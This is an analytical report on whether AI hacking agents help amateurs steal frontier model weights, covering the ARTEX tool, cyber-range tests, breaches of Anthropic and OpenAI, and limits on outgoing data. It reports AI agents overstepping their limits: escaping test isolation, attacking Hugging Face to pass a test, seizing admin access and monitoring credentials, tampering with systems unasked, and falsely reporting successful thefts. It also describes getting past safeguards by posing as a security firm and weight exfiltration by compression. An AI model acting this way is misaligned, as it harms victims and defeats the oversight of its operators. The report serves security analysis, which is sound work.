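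Check Point has the best evidence on expertise because it found ten consoles whose databases anyone could read. According to IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026), operators typically set a goal and then did little more than check progress or adjust priorities.

One operator wanted to steal certificates that developers use to sign iPhone apps. For about two weeks, AI agents run from two consoles attacked ten businesses that dealt in them, while the operator mostly asked questions such as "Which one is closest to the goal?" The agents obtained more than 300 certificates, three of which passed every check needed to be usable. Check Point estimated that the AI cost between $700 and $1,500. RAND's scheme gives an amateur about the same budget for an operation, but only several days to carry it out.

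Another operator set 292 objectives for stealing cryptocurrency and then gave no further prompts. The agents exchanged about 400,000 messages and reported 230 findings, some of them serious weaknesses. Without being told to, one agent tampered with the system that distributed a cryptocurrency service's apps. The operator earned nothing, although some agents reported successful thefts because a server had returned a success message.

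These records show that agents supplied much of the skill in the attacks. The operators may still have been skilled themselves, since an expert might also leave routine work to agents and check on it occasionally. The ten consoles are not a random sample, because people who leave their own databases open are probably less careful than the average attacker, and perhaps less skilled.

The failed cryptocurrency thefts suggest that novices still lack one kind of expertise, an understanding of the payment systems. The agents had the technical skill to get in, but neither they nor the operator turned that access into money. Someone who understood the systems would presumably have noticed that no money was arriving and changed the plan.

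#### Weak targets and noisy attacks

ARTEX has succeeded mostly against weak defences. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the FBI considers it particularly good at finding systems that companies neglect, such as supplier portals, old services and employee tools. According to UA.News, many of the attacks relied on weak or known passwords and a lack of multi-factor authentication.

Attackers have also used ARTEX to look for passwords and keys that programmers accidentally published. In one case Microsoft described, an agent went from searching for a key to stealing data in five minutes. Using such a key takes little skill, but an agent can search far more places than a person would have the patience for. The security company GitGuardian counted 28.65 million new keys and passwords in public code on GitHub in 2025. Help Net Security reports that about 64% of the valid ones GitGuardian found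 in 2022 still worked four years later.

ARTEX also sends commands so quickly that it may well set off alarms. According to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike*, Adam Meyers of the security company CrowdStrike said that an attacker working by hand typically sends up to 40 commands an hour, whereas ARTEX can exceed 1,500. However, the FBI warns that defenders have little time to react before the attack succeeds.

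The noise helps only a company that is monitoring its systems. A researcher was running ARTEX in a test when an agent escaped from the test environment and broke into an internal sales application at WorkOS, a software company. WorkOS's monitoring did not flag the activity, and the company was slow to detect the breach. The researcher came forward and deleted the customer data the agent had taken, which Help Net Security notes a criminal would not have done.

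It is unclear how long attacks that use AI tools will remain easy to detect. Google's security researchers expect stealthier attacks that need no human direction within three to six months. If they are right, novices could soon have a tool that is easy to use and hard to detect, but Google still considered the current use of such tools unsophisticated.

### New ability, more speed or more targets?

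AI might let novices do things they couldn't do before. It might instead make experts faster, or let attackers of any skill go after more targets. Only the first lowers the expertise barrier directly, but all three lead to more successful attacks, so a rise in attacks is poor evidence for any one of them. CrowdStrike observed about 45 attacks with AI agents in September 2026 and 126 in most of October, according to The Vanguard USA. Some of that increase may be due to CrowdStrike getting better at recognising such attacks.

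The effect on experts is the easiest to document. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it had disrupted an espionage campaign by a Chinese state-sponsored group it called GTG-1002. Paul, Weiss' *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack* summarises Anthropic's account, in which the group tricked Claude into acting as if it worked for a legitimate security firm, and Claude carried out 80–90% of an operation against about 30 targets. If the group's own labour had been the only limit, the same people could have run five to ten times as many operations. But this doesn't show that the group depended on Claude for expertise, since a state-sponsored group probably had hackers who could do the work.

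Anthropic's *Attack navigator* rates the campaign at the maximum level of risk, even though it used about as many techniques as medium-risk attackers do. It stood out because an agent linked the techniques together. Anthropic expects the main difference between attackers to become the software around a model, which lets the model do this.

ARTEX is free software of this kind. Like the $180 USB cable in RAND's study, it lets people use engineering they couldn't do themselves. Hackers have shared conventional attack tools for decades, so some of what ARTEX gives novices would count as ordinary software rather than uplift from AI. But a conventional tool needs someone to decide what to do next, and an ARTEX agent can make many of those decisions.

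A China-linked espionage group that CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda and has tracked since 2021 shows how much experts can gain from AI. Over 11 days in October 2026, it used a single ARTEX controller to attack more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, including foreign ministries and American defence companies. It is less clear how many of these attacks succeeded. CrowdStrike's report confirmed that the attackers had continued their activity inside nine of the organisations, but the company told a reporter that about 140 were compromised, including cases in which it had only moderate confidence.

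Vapor Panda's operators set goals, gave the agents instructions at important points, and supplied material that the agents would have struggled to get on their own. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) reports that, in an attack on a Greek government body, this material included keys from a 2022 copy of the organisation's mail directory and another key that the operator said came from a 2024 leak. The group had probably kept these keys for years or knew where to find them. A novice with the same software would not have had the keys or known where to look.

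The same article describes attacks on schools and universities in Africa and Latin America, which the security company Kaspersky attributes to Chinese-speaking operators. The operators used a different agent platform, but only after breaking in by hand. The agents took three to four days to gain control of the most powerful accounts on the network. These attackers evidently knew how to break in themselves and used AI mainly to speed up the rest.

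#### Does use by states contradict the FBI?

The FBI's claim that ARTEX serves people with little expertise could still be true even though some of its best-known users are experts, since a tool can help both experts and beginners. But the experts' results can't support a claim about beginners, and without those results there is much less evidence for the FBI's claim.

Attacks on South Korean financial companies in September and October 2026 are probably the best evidence that AI lets unskilled people break into systems they otherwise couldn't. The attacks exposed the data of about 67,000 people, and CrowdStrike thinks a financially motivated individual in China was probably responsible. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks*, this person left records of their AI sessions open to anyone on the internet and typed personal details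 into one of them, which an experienced criminal would hardly do.

A hacker who is careless about leaving traces may still be skilled, though, and CrowdStrike noted that the attacker also used traditional methods. The victims lacked basic protections such as multi-factor login, which made them easier to hack. In a separate case, South Korean police arrested seven people over attacks on more than 90 organisations and the theft of about 8.2 million records, mostly with ARTEX, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide*. If the suspects turn out to have had little training, their case would support the FBI's claim much better than the number of consoles does.

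Specialists can disagree about how skilled the attacker behind a campaign is. According to iTnews, an analyst at Google described Vapor Panda's campaign as a warning shot from unsophisticated "skids", short for script kiddies. In Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools*, Meyers calls the group already sophisticated. As AI agents do more of the work in an attack, investigators will probably find it harder to infer a person's skill from the traces left behind.

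Human expertise seems to have made a difference. Operators who guided their agents got into government networks, while those who only set goals got three usable certificates and an empty wallet. The targets and aims were very different, so this comparison is only suggestive. The security company Arete took a similar view of another campaign, an attack on equipment that protects company networks. It concluded in *Threat Actor Leverages AI to Breach FortiGate Devices* that AI can improve efficiency at scale but does not replace technical skill.

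#### More targets

Almost every account of ARTEX mentions that attackers can pursue more targets at once. Greig reports that Amazon found smaller groups running several campaigns at a scale they couldn't manage before. CrowdStrike, quoted in the National Law Review, says a single operator can probably use more techniques on more targets than would be feasible by hand.

The National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* also reports that the company expects small teams to be able to expand their attacks quickly.

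This matters most to attackers who will take any victim. If an attacker has a 5% chance against each organisation, close to the nine in 200 that CrowdStrike confirmed for Vapor Panda, attacking 200 organisations would produce about ten successes. Someone who wants one particular company's weights still has a 5% chance, however many other organisations they could attack. Attacking more organisations helps a weight thief only if it opens more routes to the same company, for instance through its suppliers. The FBI says ARTEX can do some of this by mapping which organisations trust each other and attacking the weaker ones.

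### Who can get this help?

Closed models refuse many requests for help with hacking, but these refusals have often slowed users down rather than stopped them. In RAND's trial, half the participants with AI met at least one refusal, and 40% of those participants had to follow up three or more times. Che and colleagues found that models rarely refused when asked for help one small step at a time, even though the same models identified the danger when asked about it separately.

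Developers have since tightened their controls. Booz Allen's *Cyber Weapon Index* (2026) reports that every American frontier provider it tested by October 2026 restricted attacks by its models, although some of these models could still help find software flaws. In Check Point's ten databases, only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 triggered any safeguards, and the operator switched to more permissive Chinese models.

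Most ARTEX users seem to start with such models anyway. The FBI found that DeepSeek's Flash models were the most common choice, because they are capable and fairly cheap, and show no noticeable safeguards when the user presents an attack as a security test. At the rate Check Point estimated for the certificate thefts, the 1.4 billion tokens that Vapor Panda's planning agents read during one intrusion would cost about $27 to $58. Some attackers avoid even this cost by stealing other people's access to AI models.

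The security company Flashpoint found that some criminals avoid providers altogether by privately running models with the safeguards removed, according to SiliconANGLE's *Criminals have moved AI out of testing and into daily use* (2026). ARTEX is as hard to withdraw as an open-weight model. Its developer took the original down on 8 October 2026, but by then users had made more than 12,000 copies on GitHub, and a commercial version is on sale.

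Refusals therefore mainly keep novices away from the newest capabilities until open-weight models catch up. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that this takes four to seven months for cyber tasks, and Epoch AI later estimated six to seven months. The models that solved RAND's challenges were available by April 2026, so if the lag holds, open-weight models with similar skills should have appeared by November at the latest. The lag gives defenders a few months to find and fix flaws with a closed model before every attacker has a comparable one. This only helps organisations that install the fixes, and ARTEX's victims had often neglected much simpler precautions.

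## Would that help be enough against a frontier AI laboratory?

Most known victims of ARTEX had weak defences, and a frontier laboratory presumably has better ones. To get past those defences, an amateur or a small group would probably need AI to raise them by at least one of RAND's capacity classes, for example from a lone professional (OC2) to the equivalent of ten experienced ones (OC3). Skill is only part of that difference, because an OC3 attacker also has more time, money and colleagues.

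AI could make up for the missing colleagues if an agent could carry out an entire long attack by itself. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested whether agents can do this.

### A 32-step attack on a simulated company

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes The Last Ones, a cyber range (a simulated network for testing attacks safely) that AISI built to imitate a company's internal network. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that people would need 20 hours to complete it.

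In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all 10 attempts, so the seven failed ones must have averaged about 18. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the two models that had solved RAND's hacking challenges, came next, averaging 16. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

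Ten attempts are too few to measure success rates precisely. The 95% confidence interval is 7% to 65% for three successes and 26% to 88% for six, so the apparent doubling could be luck. But the newer version also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had finished it before, which makes a real improvement more likely.

A small gain in reliability can make a big difference over so many steps. If every step were equally hard and a single failure ended the attempt, then

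chance of finishing = (chance of passing one step)³²

A model would need to pass each step 96.3% of the time to finish the range in 30% of attempts, and 98.4% of the time to finish in 60%. Real steps vary in difficulty, and an agent can often retry one that went wrong. Still, a small gain in reliability at each step may explain why, within a couple of months, models went from never finishing the range to finishing it more than half the time.

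Money also helps. AISI gave each attempt up to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached that limit. AISI expects the model would have done better with more tokens. If so, attackers can buy some of the ability they lack, which favours a syndicate over an amateur with $1,000.

#### How a laboratory differs from the range

AISI's ranges give the attacker network access at the start, so they don't test whether an agent could break in from outside. They also have no active defenders or defensive software, and models aren't penalized for setting off alerts. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone has given it access, and can't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. AISI lists the same gaps in a later comparison of open-weight and closed models. An attacker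 who controlled a laboratory's office network might still not reach the weights if the laboratory stores them on a separate system.

Alarms could greatly reduce a model's success rate. Suppose, as an invented example, that each step had a 5% chance of alerting a defender who then removed the intruder. The chance of getting through all 32 steps unnoticed would be 0.95³², or about 19%. A model that finishes in 60% of attempts without defenders would then finish in about 12%. With a 10% chance of an alert at each step, it would finish in about 2%.

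A model that succeeds 30% of the time on the cyber range has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. Failed attempts there use up only computing time, whereas a real company could respond to the first one.

Agents' ability to avoid detection may therefore matter more than their ability to hack. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compares OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026 with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Average success on individual tasks rose from 94% with Sol to 100% with Astra in simulated network attacks, and from 85% to 100% in finding and exploiting software flaws, but only from 51% to 52% in evading detection. Irregular considers Astra a meaningful risk to real systems but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

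An agent's poor stealth helps a defender only if the defender's monitoring detects it. When AISI let agents attack a copy of its own systems, with the same defences as the originals, a basic commercial alerting system flagged none of their activity as a security event. AISI also uses more advanced monitoring, and a frontier laboratory presumably does too. But a company can't assume that an off-the-shelf product will detect an agent just because the agent is noisy.

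### What agents reached at Hugging Face and OpenAI

An accident in July 2026 gives some evidence of how agents fare against a real company whose staff are trying to stop them, which a simulation can't show. OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never intended to release. It had switched off some safeguards and meant to keep the agents off the internet. They reached it anyway and attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face to find ways to pass the test. No human chose the target or directed the attack.

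According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of the server processes that handle datasets for Hugging Face's live site. They gained full control of at least one machine and administrator access to part of the company's cloud systems. They also obtained passwords and keys, a limited amount of internal data and four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from running code in one place to administrator access across several groups of machines.

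The agents exploited zero-days, which RAND's experts had thought an amateur was unlikely to find. But the agents also used login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed on the internet, which takes little skill.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how the agents organised themselves. The three researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days and studied about 1,300 records of individual agents' work. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Others put their own tasks at risk by running experiments to get information for the group.

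RAND's classes depend partly on the number of people, but an agent is not equivalent to a professional, so 700 cooperating agents do not necessarily belong high on the scale. The coordinating agent reported "too many duplicate efforts", and OpenAI mentions various attacks that failed. The agents may have done the work of a much smaller expert team, and nobody seems to have measured how much smaller.

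Few amateurs could have paid for an attack like this. OpenAI doesn't say what the agents cost to run, but Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of computing credits just to investigate the incident. That is 400 times an OC1 attacker's budget and nearly half of a syndicate's.

#### How the defenders did

Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the attack, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged when it announced that its own models were involved. By then the agents had administrator-level access. The Record reports that Hugging Face logged more than 17,000 attack events and found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the public models on its site.

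OpenAI was slower to notice what was happening in its own systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings or failed to act on them. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, after agents in an earlier run of the same test took control of an internal service. On-call staff traced the activity to the test and decided they didn't need to stop it. OpenAI took the service offline on 5 July and resumed its hacking tests two days later. It did not connect its agents to the attack on Hugging Face until 20 July.

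OpenAI's staff had a reason to expect hacking from a hacking test, which made an alarm about it easier to dismiss. They might have acted on an alarm set off by an outside thief. Even so, the chance of an alert in the calculation above is really the chance that someone both sees the alert and acts on it.

#### Did the agents reach any weights?

On 19 July, agents gained administrator control of a group of machines in OpenAI's research cloud, in activity that OpenAI describes as separate from the Hugging Face attack. They read 956 stored secrets, a category that includes passwords and keys. These included credentials for the tool OpenAI used to monitor its security.

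OpenAI's report doesn't list model weights among the things the agents reached, either at Hugging Face or in OpenAI's own systems, but it doesn't explicitly say they reached none. It says the incident did not affect customer data or the working of OpenAI's products, and neither phrase covers weights. Wijk and colleagues can't settle the question because their investigation did not include the compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

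After the incident, OpenAI moved the weights of the research model and related models into restricted storage, removed the copies from where researchers had kept them, and began changing the encryption keys. Some copies had therefore been easier to reach before, at least for researchers, but the 956 secrets would not necessarily have given access to them. OpenAI may have restricted access mainly to stop its own staff from running the model again.

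The two halves of the incident are evidence about different kinds of attacker. In OpenAI's systems, the agents started inside the research environment with valid credentials for an internal service. An outsider would first have had to gain that access, so the closest human equivalent is an insider, whom RAND places in OC3. At Hugging Face the agents were outsiders, but Hugging Face isn't a frontier developer with a secret model to guard. OpenAI calls the systems its agents attacked "hardened", which seems to conflict with Irregular's finding about fully hardened targets. The word has no fixed meaning, and the two companies probably meant different levels of protection.

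The agents were trying to pass a test, so the incident also doesn't show what they would have reached if someone had told them to find weights. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's investigation, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been somewhat cautious. A thief could have given it a more harmful goal and more time.

### Testers inside Anthropic and OpenAI

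In October 2026, a security start-up called Cathedral made a more deliberate attack on a frontier laboratory, getting into some of Anthropic's internal systems as part of a programme that pays outsiders to find weaknesses. Neither company appears to have published a full account. The press reports rely on *The Washington Post*, whose journalists saw a draft of Cathedral's report.

According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, Cathedral's AI agents took less than 12 hours to find a way into Anthropic's systems through flaws in other companies' business software. They reached meeting transcripts, information on salaries and job offers, and employees' messages on the chat service Slack, some of which discussed advanced AI models. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had accessed a "limited set" of its sales, personnel and IT systems, but said the startup hadn't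 accessed source code or model weights.

It is unclear how much of this success was due to AI. TechRadar reports that Cathedral's human researchers tried for a few days and failed before the agents succeeded, which would be strong evidence of uplift. But UA.News' *Cathedral startup gained access to Anthropic data in under 12 hours* relays a different explanation from Anthropic, that Cathedral spent those days on Anthropic's own software and then moved on to other suppliers' products. The humans might also have succeeded against the easier target. In both accounts, the 12-hour figure excludes several days of earlier work.

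Both companies have a reason to slant their accounts. Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026) notes that Cathedral sells AI-based security services, so an alarming report is good advertising for it. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. It accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications and not disclosing all of its activity. Cathedral replies that it kept its access to a minimum. Alex Stamos, chief of security at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings at the *Post*'s request. He thought that Cathedral had found something big and that Anthropic could have done much better.

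Anthropic also says that its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it shut off the access the same day. Infobae points out that this was still too late to stop Cathedral from reading salaries and transcripts. A thief who only needs to read something can succeed within hours of an alarm, but one who has to copy a very large file may need longer.

Cathedral had raised $160 million, and its founders include a former chief data officer of the Pentagon. 24 Chasa's *Стартъп на бивши служители на Мъск проби защитата на Anthropic* adds that at least three federal agencies had given it contracts. A senior official in the Trump administration described Cathedral as "a bunch of kids who have just started a company", but its money and staff seem closer to those of an attacker at OC3 or above than to an amateur's, although it may have used little of either for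 this attack.

Infobae also describes a much cheaper case from July 2026, in which three researchers from Hacktron AI got from OpenAI's public developer forum to its internal code repository in under 72 hours. They spent less than $3,000 on AI, and OpenAI paid them a $6,500 reward. If this account is right, they stayed well within an OC2 attacker's budget and time, although there were three of them instead of one. They described themselves as three guys with AI subscriptions, but they were also specialists in finding security flaws. A novice with the same subscriptions might not have known where to start or which leads to follow.

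#### The office and the vault

Infobae suggests thinking of each AI laboratory as two companies. One builds the models and guards them closely. The other pays salaries, sells licences and uses ordinary business software such as Slack. Intruders got into the second, but Infobae claims that the attacks "bounced off" the wall around the models.

The distinction is useful, but that claim goes too far. None of the accounts describes either team trying to reach the weights, and testers in a reward programme have good reason to stop well short of them. We therefore can't tell from these accounts how well the weights are protected. The two companies are also less separate than Infobae suggests, since Hacktron reached internal code, which belongs to the business of building models and products.

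Access to a laboratory's office systems could help an attacker steal the weights even if the weights are stored elsewhere. Messages and personnel records might show who works with the weights, who is unhappy with their pay and how colleagues address each other, which would make deception or bribery easier. RAND already rated deceiving employees as one of an amateur's best methods, and an AI agent that can read thousands of internal messages in an afternoon would presumably improve the odds of success.

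Several of these cases involve suppliers. In May 2026, attackers who had compromised a widely used piece of free software reached two OpenAI employees' devices and took a limited number of credentials, according to Reuters' *OpenAI says no user data breached after security issue with open-source library* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that they had compromised its intellectual property. CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* reports that Anthropic was looking into unauthorised access to Mythos through a supplier. Such access would let someone use the model without obtaining its weights. Even a laboratory that defends its own software well may depend on dozens of companies with weaker defences.

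### What advice can't supply

RAND's 38 methods allow a rough estimate of how far an amateur could get if AI gave them the technical ability of a standard state operation (OC4) but no extra money, people or access. About 20 of the methods are mainly digital and involve attacking or bypassing software, passwords, access controls or AI systems. Fifteen involve people, buildings, eavesdropping or isolated networks. The other three go through suppliers, and it is debatable how much of their difficulty is technical.

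The table shows how many methods in each group give an attacker a better than 20% chance of succeeding. The last row is an estimate that assumes the amateur matches the state wherever the work is technical.

| Attacker | Mainly digital (20) | Through suppliers (3) | People, buildings and isolated networks (15) | All (38) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur | 9 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| OC2: lone professional | 12 | 2 | 1 | 15 |
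| OC3: crime syndicate or insider | 18 | 3 | 8 | 29 |
| OC4: standard state operation | 20 | 3 | 14 | 37 |
| Amateur with an OC4 attacker's technical ability | 20 | 0–3 | 1 | 21–24 |

This amateur would outdo a crime syndicate at digital attacks and be no better than any other amateur at the rest. No single RAND class describes such an attacker, because in RAND's classes skill, money and manpower rise together. The estimate is also generous to the amateur, since states do well at digital attacks partly because they have time and can buy or stockpile flaws they didn't find themselves.

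#### Insiders

An AI assistant can make an employee who is already willing to betray their employer more dangerous, but it can't produce such an employee. In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer, whom it accuses of hiding a recording device in a meeting room used by the company's executives. According to Infobae, the charges allege that ChatGPT provided the instructions for building the device. 24 Chasa also reports an arrest over the bugging of an OpenAI conference room.

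If the accusation is true, the engineer got the know-how from AI and already had access through work. An outsider with the same instructions would have had nowhere to put the device. This suggests that AI advice helps most when someone already has access and lacks only technical skill. Many laboratory employees would fit that description, including some whose work has little to do with engineering. So even if AI doesn't help outsiders recruit insiders, it may increase the number of insiders who could steal something.

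#### Buildings and hardware

A physical attack needs someone on site who will risk arrest, however good the AI's advice is. A remote agent cannot connect to a network that has no outside connection, which is why RAND's highest level of protection keeps stored weights on one.

Tampering with hardware before it reaches the laboratory is even harder. AI might help design the altered part, but the attacker would also need to manufacture it and get it into a delivery bound for that laboratory. A state can pressure a manufacturer or intercept a shipment, but a small group would probably have to bribe someone, and would again face the difficulty of finding a willing insider.

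#### Patience

AI speeds up the work involved in an attack. The agents at Hugging Face took hours to do what might have taken human hackers days or weeks. Faster hacking doesn't shorten other delays, such as waiting for an employer to hire an accomplice or for a data centre to replace its machines.

Agents can keep trying long after most people would have given up. In the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, the 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved. These made up 22% of all the tasks but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to start probing their surroundings the longer they worked. An attacker who could keep paying for computing could use this persistence to wait for a laboratory to make a mistake.

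### Who could now reach a laboratory?

Some people think many weaker actors could soon be able to attack frontier laboratories. OpenAI expects criminals and others to copy what its agents did. It considers attacks by groups of cooperating agents a credible near-term threat to large organisations, and thinks they will be more sophisticated than the July attack. The access to Anthropic's Slack was described in the newsletter thezvi as the scariest of that week's hacks. In the same newsletter, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes that red teamers and other well-meaning hackers carried out most of the important hacks so far, but he expects that to change.

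The Trump administration official drew a different lesson from the Cathedral case, that China "potentially" isn't far behind. This worry is reasonable, but it isn't evidence that weaker actors are catching up, because China had plenty of skilled hackers before AI agents existed. If a start-up could read Anthropic's messages within 12 hours, a capable state could probably have read them without AI.

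The opposing view is that the remaining barriers are access and time rather than knowledge. Nobody is publicly known to have reached a frontier laboratory's closed weights with AI, and no attack on a fully hardened target succeeded in Irregular's tests. If stealing the weights takes an insider, a physical visit or years of waiting, a group that can't arrange these will not succeed through better hacking alone.

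The answer depends mainly on whether an attacker can get from a laboratory's ordinary systems to its weights by purely digital means. If so, a small group is held back mostly by its lack of expertise, which AI could supply to anyone who can pay for it. But if copying the weights requires a second person's approval, or if the weights are on an isolated network, even excellent hacking skills would not be enough. The answer probably differs between laboratories, and between models within one laboratory, since researchers need to work with new models every day.

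The July incident makes it harder to be confident that no such route exists. Agents using only software gained administrator control over part of OpenAI's research cloud and obtained hundreds of its secrets. OpenAI has since tightened its defences, so the same attack might fail now, but it also believed its test environment was secure before July.

Weaker attackers also need a model that is good enough and willing to help. AISI found that open-weight models had been catching up in hacking, but warned that this doesn't predict whether they will match the recent jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Moonshot may be deliberately slowing this progress. Its statement, quoted in thezvi, says it designed its new Kimi K3.1 Pro to have offensive ability "below what our pipeline can produce" and that this ability is behind that of closed frontier models. If other developers of open-weight models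 do the same, amateurs will get this kind of help later, though a single developer that doesn't could make it available to all of them sooner.

The evidence is very uneven across RAND's classes. There is no public case of amateurs (OC1) using AI to get anywhere inside a frontier laboratory, and the cyber ranges test only the models, not the people who might use them. Hacktron is the closest to an OC2 case, and Cathedral had at least the resources of an OC3 group. The agents inside OpenAI's systems started from something like an insider's position and had far more computing power than a small group could afford. None of these cases provides much evidence about states (OC4 and OC5).

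AI has probably moved small teams of skilled people up by about one class for digital attacks on a laboratory's ordinary business systems or code. This estimate rests on a few cases, two of which come from companies that sell security services. There is much less reason to think that AI has helped amateurs enough for them to threaten a laboratory. No public evidence yet shows that it has helped either group reach the weights.

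## Can so large a file be taken out unnoticed?

An intruder who reaches the weights still has to copy them to a machine outside the company. Most of what hackers steal is small. Years of somebody's email may fit on a phone, but the weights of a one-trillion-parameter model take up a terabyte. Greenblatt (2024) points out in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* that because the weights are so large, a limit on outgoing data might protect them even if it is far too loose to protect emails or source code.

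### How long the transfer takes

The time a thief needs depends on three quantities:

transfer time = size of the file ÷ (compression factor × permitted rate)

The compression factor is how many times smaller the thief can make the file before sending it, and the permitted rate is how fast data can leave without being blocked. A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so the transfer takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours, at 1 gigabit per second (Gbit/s). At 10 megabits per second (Mbit/s), it takes 9.3 days.

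| Permitted rate | 1 TB file | Same file compressed fourfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours | 33 minutes |
| 100 Mbit/s | 22 hours | 5.6 hours |
| 10 Mbit/s | 9.3 days | 2.3 days |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days | 23 days |

Many offices have a 1 Gbit/s connection. Without a limit, then, this stage takes an evening and very little skill.

A slow transfer gives the defender more time to notice it. If, in a hypothetical case, the defender had a 10% chance each day of discovering the theft, the thief would have a 38% chance of completing a 9.3-day transfer unnoticed and a 78% chance of completing a 2.3-day transfer of the compressed file. The defender also has to act on what it notices. After the June alarm, OpenAI took eight days to shut down the service its agents controlled. In that time, a thief sending data at 10 Mbit/s could have copied most of a terabyte.

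### Limiting what can leave

An egress limit caps how much data can leave a system in a given time. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes (GB) can leave a data centre, nobody can steal more than 10 GB from it over the network. This holds no matter how the attacker got in or how good their software is, which is true of few other defences.

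In May 2025, Anthropic introduced an early version of limits on the rate of outgoing traffic from the systems that hold its model weights. According to its *Activating ASL3 Protections*, the company can block a transfer that uses an unusual amount of bandwidth. It expects the limits to become low enough that stealing the weights before being detected would be very difficult, even for someone who had otherwise taken over much of its network. Anthropic called the 2025 controls "preliminary", and its longer report on the same measures listed reducing "exceptions and bypasses" to its security controls among the work still to do. Exceptions matter because a thief needs only one route without a limit.

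A company that sells access to its model can't set the limit on outgoing data close to zero, because it has to send answers to its customers. A service that sends a terabyte of answers a day averages about 93 Mbit/s. A thief who used all of that capacity could take a terabyte of weights in a day, but customers would complain that their answers had stopped arriving, so the thief could use only part of it. The protection a limit offers therefore depends on how the volume of answers compares with the size of the weights.

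Greenblatt compared the size of a model's weights with the size of its output, using an imagined GPT-6 with 100 TB of weights. If the model wrote a 100,000-token book for each of the world's 8 billion people, it would produce 800 trillion tokens. If the company could compress them to 0.1 bits per token, the books would take up 10 TB. A thief who controlled every outgoing bit while the model wrote them could therefore take only a tenth of the weights.

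The estimate depends heavily on the figure of 0.1 bits per token. To compress text that far, the company would keep a weaker model outside the guarded data centre and send out only what that model could not predict. An experiment with small models achieved less than 1 bit per token, but Greenblatt thought 0.1 unlikely without further measures. At 1 bit per token, the books take up 100 TB, as much as the weights, and the guarantee no longer holds.

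The size of the model matters just as much. Kimi K3, at 2.8 TB, is less than a thirtieth the size Greenblatt assumed for GPT-6. He later noted that the trend towards smaller models had made his proposal somewhat less compelling. Reasoning models partly make up for this, since they produce a lot of intermediate text that customers don't need to receive. A reply under *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* calls it a core assumption that the total outflow and the weights are of comparable size.

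Greenblatt estimated about a 25% chance that such limits could cheaply force thieves into physical theft, and about a 60% chance that they would at least be a useful line of defence. He says he isn't a security expert and wrote the essay in about four hours, so these estimates are best read as one informed person's guesses.

Rinberg and Carrell's team tried a more extreme way of reducing the outflow. A small model attempts a problem and asks a large one ten yes-or-no questions about its attempt, so only ten bits have to leave the large model's data centre. Depending on the test, this let the small model solve between 7% and 72% of the problems that it had failed but a larger model had solved. But on the easier tests it did nearly as well when it answered its own questions. The large model was also given the correct answers, which it wouldn't have for a real customer's problem. The team suggests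 that a company could restrict its most capable model's output in this way, but has not tested this as a defence. Customers would get noticeably worse answers than the large model could give them directly.

Limits on network traffic don't stop somebody from carrying the weights out on a storage drive. Greenblatt thinks forcing thieves to do this is a big win, and RAND's ratings support him, since they place physical attacks among the methods that amateurs and lone professionals are worst at. An intruder could also run the model on the company's own machines without taking the weights. Greenblatt thinks this would be considerably less bad than losing the file, because the company can end the intruder's access once it finds out.

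### How far can a thief compress the weights?

Companies commonly quantise their models to a half or a quarter of the original size, so a thief may find a smaller copy ready-made. The thief can then compress it further than the company could, because the company's model must stay fast and accurate enough for customers, while the stolen copy doesn't have to work until the thief has repaired it with more training. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) investigated how much smaller a thief could make the file this way.

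They tested it on Qwen2-1.5B, an open-weight model with 1.5 billion parameters. They compressed it from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15, about a fourteenth of its original size (they describe this as 16-fold compression), and then trained it on a billion tokens, around 0.01% of its original training data. The retrained model scored 54.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, compared with 56.5% for the original. Random weights given the same training scored 25.6%, about as well as guessing, so the retrained model's ability must have come from the compressed file.

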